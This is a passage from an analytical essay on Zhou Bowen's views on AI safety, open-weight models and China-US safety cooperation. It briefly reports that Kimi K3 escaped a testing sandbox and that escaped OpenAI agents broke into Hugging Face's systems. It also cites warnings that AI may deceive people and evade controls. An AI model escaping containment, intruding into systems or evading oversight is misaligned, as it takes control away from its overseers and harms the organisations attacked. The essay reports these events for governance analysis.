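But a confirmed proof would also support his explanation of why AI does well at some things. Formal proofs are more like programs than experiments, because a computer can check them quickly and with near certainty. If fast, reliable checking made AI good at coding, mathematics should be one of the next fields to follow. Biology and chemistry, where experiments take weeks, remain a fair test of the rest of his argument. An AI system that made a series of major experimental discoveries with no more feedback than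 human scientists get would refute that part.

Zhou drew a different lesson. He said that people had led the work in all his examples of AI in science by defining the questions, building the datasets and designing the prompts. That is partly true, but people had been defining the Navier–Stokes question since the nineteenth century without answering it. He also said that AI had not yet produced a paradigm shift and would need two or three more jumps in ability to assist scientists well at the frontier. A paradigm shift is hard to test for, because historians often recognise one only decades later.

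He used the proof to claim that AI saves the most time on the oldest and most basic problems. The agents took 88 hours, or 0.005 per cent of the nearly 200 years that people had spent. However, this figure compares the length of a computer run with the age of a question. Ten thousand agents ran for those 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. For any given run time, the percentage also falls as the problem gets older, so the pattern is largely a result of how he calculated it.

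### Mountains, tigers and delegation

Zhou's July 2026 comparison to a mountain climb also implies that safety work helps capability instead of competing with it. The reported results for SafeWork-R1 are consistent with this view. But the two still compete for budgets, much as in the tug of war he rejected, because a chip running safety tests cannot train a larger model at the same time. Zhou assumed this kind of competition when he complained about investment in 2024.

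In the same interview with The Paper, he divided the risks of AI into two kinds. As a tool, AI can help people attack computer networks, but it can also find and repair the weaknesses that attackers use. As a "cognitive subject", a thing that thinks for itself, AI has uncertain limits in the short, medium and long term. He compared it to a tiger cub that looks adorable when small but may turn on people once grown.

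Most of this was already in his 2024 list of risks, which included both malicious use and loss of control. The grouping is new and helpful because the two kinds of risk need different remedies. Filters and user checks can reduce misuse, but they do much less against a system that itself acts to evade them, which is where the case for built-in safety is strongest. The tone was also graver than in his 2024 plenary speech, which referred to science-fiction films.

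Zhou argued for governance on the grounds that experts can be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, the pioneer of neural networks, had predicted in the mid-2010s that radiologists would lose their jobs within five years, and had recently admitted that he was wrong. According to Zhou, Hinton overestimated the speed of the technology and underestimated how closely it is tied to social institutions. Hinton's error is a reason to prepare for several outcomes, but it does not show whether experts are now overestimating or underestimating AI. A sceptic could also cite it against the tiger analogy.

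Zhou stated the most substantial new idea in two sentences at the end of the conference's main forum on 17 July. He said that AI may act for people but cannot bear responsibility for them, and that people should never hand over agency faster than they can verify AI. Jiemian News reported the remarks in *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责，让渡代理权的速度，不应超过我们验证AI的能力* (2026).

This rule improves on the 45-degree law. It sets only an upper limit, so nobody can cite it to argue that there is too much safety. It also applies to particular decisions. Before a hospital stops having doctors review an AI system's diagnoses, it can ask whether it has any way of checking them, whereas it has no way to measure the slope of AI progress. Going by Zhou's account of coding and research, the rule would permit delegation first where checking is quick, as with software and proofs, and much later in medicine or government.

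His advice to business is in tension with this. That same week he compared companies with early factory owners, who replaced their water wheels with steam engines but left the factories beside remote rivers. The large gains came when owners moved to the cities and rebuilt production around the engine, and he expected the same of AI. Companies built around AI would have fewer fixed jobs and more temporary combinations of skills. Such a company delegates a great deal at once and may find it harder to identify who is responsible when something goes wrong.

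The tension is sharper in his plans for science. In September he named three conditions for joining AI and science. The first is a "flywheel" of autonomous evolution, in which AI keeps improving itself as it proposes hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results, much as a doctoral student grows into a senior scientist. The others are experiments that check the AI's reasoning against reality and complete records of what it tried, including failures. His laboratory's new platform, Intern-Duanyan (书生·端砚), is meant to supply all three, with links to automated laboratories.

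Some of this would make AI easier to trust. Zhou said that AI answers with no traceable source or reasoning cannot support reliable science, and that a mistake with a scientific instrument is more dangerous than one with ordinary software. He also said that human minds, curiosity and values should always set the direction. But the red lines adopted in his 2024 position paper include autonomous improvement, and he acknowledged that in much of research a self-improving system would get no clear feedback from outside. People can verify the least in those cases, and under his July rule they would delegate such work last.

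## Open models and international cooperation, 2024 to 2026

Built-in safety matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's filters. Zhou's reported remarks on when publishing weights is wise are brief and noncommittal, although he runs a laboratory that publishes them and his country's government promotes open-weight models.

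### What Zhou has said about openness

Between 2024 and 2026, Zhou came close to making both of the usual arguments for open models. One is that outside researchers can inspect the models and improve their safety, and the other is that poorer countries get AI they could not afford to build.

In his closing remarks at the forum on 5 July 2024, Zhou called for global collaboration on safety and for technology sharing. Concordia AI's summary of the remarks does not mention open models. The speech is evidence that he wanted countries to share safety work, but not that he wanted companies to publish model weights, since a laboratory can share a test for deception without releasing its models.

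A year later he did mention open source, but only as one of his reasons for endogenous safety. He treated open models as something safety researchers had to deal with, and did not say whether they were good.

Zhou came closest to stating a general view on open and closed models in July 2026. The Paper presented his answer in the context of an apparent split between China, whose open models had become some of the world's best, and the United States, which seemed to be moving towards closed ones. In the reporter's paraphrase, Zhou said that both kinds of model have value and that companies should choose according to their business model. He then discussed combining general models with a company's private expertise, comparing the general model to water and the company to a boat that rises with the water while its owner still steers.

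Zhou was probably answering different questions in 2024 and 2026, so his apparent retreat from sharing to commerce may not be a change of view. In 2024 he was discussing what countries should do with knowledge about safety, and in 2026 what a company should do with a product. Someone can consistently want safety methods to be public and let a company decide whether to release its model weights.

The 2026 answer is still odd coming from Zhou, because it leaves out risk. Under his laboratory's framework, a company's business model should be the deciding factor only for models in the green zone, where the risk is lowest. Zhou may have taken this for granted in a conversation about business.

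Zhou's laboratory has gone further toward openness in practice than he has in his public statements. Graylin and colleagues note that it is known abroad for InternLM, a family of open-weight language models. It also runs OpenCompass, a testing platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks and compares open and proprietary models. The laboratory is evidently willing to publish models like InternLM, but this doesn't show what Zhou would think of publishing a much more dangerous one.

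The Chinese government is more enthusiastic about open models than Zhou. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a compliance system for open source and safety guidelines for open-source communities. At the 2026 World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping put openness first among his proposals for governing AI, according to China Central Television's current affairs programme *焦点访谈* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, saw a strategic motive, since popular open models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The Paper published Zhou's even-handed remark two days after Xi's speech. Zhou could easily have repeated the official line but was less enthusiastic, which makes the remark slightly better evidence of what he thinks.

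### Models that nobody can recall

At the same conference, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objected that developers cannot recall a model after releasing it. Some developers of open models accept this. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, which have been downloaded more than four billion times, said at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that open models spread widely and that developers cannot repair them online as they can closed ones. *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (China Youth Daily, 2026) also reports him saying that open models lack outside barriers and depend heavily on endogenous safety, which anyone who holds the weights can try to get round.

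The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a very large model, on 27 July 2026. In August the model got out of a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Moonshot could have limited access to a closed model while it investigated, but by then anyone who wanted Kimi K3 could already have had a copy.

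Openness also has safety benefits. Liu said that more academics can study a model's safety when they can see inside it, and that defenders can run open models themselves. In July 2026, after escaped OpenAI agents broke into its systems, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But attackers can also keep a copy of an open model and remove the restraints its developer trained into it. The balance of benefits and risks may differ between models, and a developer that misjudges it cannot undo the release.

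One response is to grade models and restrict access to the most capable. Liu doubted that this would work, because developers may underestimate their models, and better training methods may unlock hidden abilities years later. The same problem affects the three zones that Zhou's laboratory uses. A model rated green under current methods may become more dangerous as methods improve, and its weights will still be available. Liu concluded that society should look beyond the model to laws and industry norms. One could equally conclude that developers should be slower to publish a model if they cannot tell how dangerous it will become.

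The computer scientist Xiong Hui has proposed a compromise in which a developer keeps a model's safety core closed and opens the outer parts. The developer could then repair the core after release, which would partly meet Bengio's objection. But if the outer parts work without the core, malicious users will leave it out. If the outer parts need the core, every user depends on the developer for an essential component, and the model is no longer open in the sense that most people value. Outside researchers also could not inspect the part that matters most for safety.

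In his July remark, Zhou answers neither Bengio nor Xiong. His best reply would be that safety should be built in deeply enough to survive release, but SafeWork-R1 does not yet support that reply. The model's safe behaviour comes from the ordinary training described in the Logogram essay, so someone with the weights could probably train it away by equally ordinary means. Built-in safety would answer Bengio only if it withstood deliberate attempts to remove it, a much harder test than refusing harmful requests.

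### The safety association and the Shanghai Consensus

Zhou's laboratory takes part in international cooperation through the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association launched alongside the Paris AI summit, after rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai had spent months trying to become China's safety institute. Because it is a network, the government did not have to choose between them. Singer and colleagues found that its main purpose is to represent China abroad and that it is centred on Tsinghua University, which provides its address, telephone number and several of its leading figures.

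Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, says the Shanghai laboratory builds the tools for testing advanced models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to bring them into governance. He considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, partly because it trains large models itself.

In July 2025 the association organised the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference. Huo Fupeng, the planning official who praised the 45-degree law there, also said that several institutions had set up the association with government support. No official had publicly confirmed this before. A revised set of voluntary safety commitments was released at the session, and five new signatories joined the original 17 companies. A new clause commits signatories to take part in international dialogue on safety. Concordia AI found the companies'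 accounts of how they carry out the commitments fairly generic.

In the days before the conference, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai for the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety. In their statement, the Shanghai Consensus, they warned that future systems may deceive people and escape control. They asked developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe, countries to agree on verifiable red lines, and funders to invest in safety by design.

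Zhou had spoken at the previous dialogue, in Venice, and the statement's requests are close to his own. He probably did not sign it, however. Concordia AI's partial list of signatories includes research scientists from his laboratory but not Zhou, and a list that names several less prominent people would probably have included the laboratory's director if he had signed. His absence is weak evidence about his views, because the head of a state institution may have reasons to let his staff sign instead.

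The dialogues have since come closer to addressing open models. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports that participants at the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Such groups can download a leading open model even though they cannot train one.

### Hinton's proposal to share kindness

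In a public conversation with Zhou on 26 July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested that developers might use separate techniques to make AI intelligent and to make it kind. If so, countries could openly share what they learn about kindness while still competing over intelligence.

A country gains little by withholding techniques for making AI kind from a rival, since a system that turned on people could also harm people in other countries. But the plan works only if these techniques are separate from those that make AI more intelligent, and Hinton was unsure that a method for making today's AI kind would still work on a much more intelligent system. He compared the problem to Newton's laws, which work well at low speeds but fail near the speed of light. He thought the idea might be wrong but deserved serious research. Zhang (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are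 Already Conscious in Shanghai*, reports no reply from Zhou on this point, only a remark by him about AI forecasts of typhoons.

Zhou's other positions make Hinton's plan harder to carry out, though this is an inference and Zhou is not known to have said it. Hinton's plan depends on separating safety from capability, while Zhou wants developers to build them together. In 2026, Zhou described safety as a foothold for the next step up the mountain. If that is right, a country that shares safety work with a rival also helps it build more capable models. A government would want to keep an architecture secret if it made models both safer and more capable.

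Judging from SafeWork-R1, the conflict may be smaller in practice. The laboratory added the safety training to a finished model, so it could give another country its safety checker and training recipe without handing over a stronger model. But sharing the safety alone may become harder the more fully Zhou succeeds in building it into a model from the start.

Even then, countries could still exchange evidence that a method fails, or tests that reveal deception, without explaining how to train a leading model. Zhou later proposed something similar.

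### Shared tests and incident reports

In its August 2026 profile *Zhou Bowen*, TIME (2026) reported him as saying that China and the United States do not need identical systems of governance, as long as they share testing methods and promptly report incidents to each other. He had recently become chair of a working group on TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The group dates from March 2026 and is to help decide how to measure the risks of the most advanced AI.

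The proposal is much more modest than a treaty. Each government could keep its own laws, and neither would have to reveal how its companies train models. At the 2026 conference, Graylin heard speakers make a similar case for common terms for incidents, a common reporting form and agreed thresholds for urgent action. Their precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining adversaries.

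Such a system would cover events like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Other developers could learn from a prompt report which controls had failed, and Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox the following month suggests that Chinese developers need the same information. But an honest report also describes a weakness that an adversary might exploit, so a government could classify the most important incidents. Tests have a similar drawback, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

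Another question is who would run the tests. Triolo points out that Zhou's laboratory develops advanced models, receives government support, does commercial work and may evaluate its competitors. He found little public evidence that the laboratory can compel Chinese companies to hand over models before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval. The US government would have good reason to want another evaluator to check the results, and Chinese companies might want this too.

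### How responsible is China's role?

Zhou told The Paper in July 2026 that China was playing an increasingly important part in governing AI and was acting as a responsible major country. He gave three reasons. The first was that China had advanced across the field, from talent and computing power to models and applications. The second was that its leaders had kept to a strategy of coordinating development and security, while America's two parties kept changing course and European countries disagreed. The third was that Chinese researchers offered technical solutions that they had put into practice.

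Much of this is official language, but it is still possible to check the claims.

The first reason is about strength more than responsibility, and it overstates China's computing power. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones and Chinese developers still trained their leading models largely on foreign hardware.

The second has more support. China's September 2024 safety framework, issued under the guidance of its internet regulator, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The regulator's 2025 version added the prevention of loss of control as a principle, and rules of May 2026 require developers of AI agents to be able to detect and block improper behaviour. These steps are serious and show some consistency, but the regulators' main concern is still control of information, a different priority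 from Zhou's. Graylin's contacts described comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted in DigiChina's forum that China still imposes only modest requirements on the general models themselves.

His third reason is true of his own laboratory but much less true of Chinese products. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites two sources on how well models resist misuse: Concordia AI's public monitor of 47 advanced models, and work by Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI. Both rank OpenAI and Anthropic first, then Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and Chinese models last. Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Zhou's laboratory, so hostility is unlikely to explain its ranking. However, most of the gap between the two countries disappears without OpenAI and Anthropic. China is therefore not uniquely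 careless, but the safeguards on its models do not support a claim to leadership.

### The setting in late 2026

China now has its own international AI organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. It focuses on training and on access to AI for developing countries, and Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for participants from those countries.

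This could help widen access, which people often hope open models will do. It is less useful for Zhou's August proposal, which depends on both leading AI powers taking part, because the United States is not a member. Graylin suggests that nonmember countries could join its technical work on testing standards, which would be one way to begin.

Zhou's advice that companies should choose between open and closed models may also matter less if the state chooses for them. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, including some unreleased ones. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum, thought it unclear whether the discussion came from concern about safety or fear of losing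 know-how. A ban could prevent some irreversible releases in either case, but one meant to protect know-how might also stop Chinese researchers from sharing safety methods.

The official press was still praising openness in late November. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) commended Moonshot for releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the largest open model in the world.

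Direct talks between the United States and China are the most obvious place for shared tests and incident reports. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Tsinghua University Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026). AI was due to be discussed in bilateral talks in September, and guardrails were on the agenda for Trump–Xi talks in November. Chinese participants told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Zhou's proposal suits this mistrust fairly well, because each side could begin by sharing a few tests and reports of minor incidents, and stop if the other did not reciprocate.
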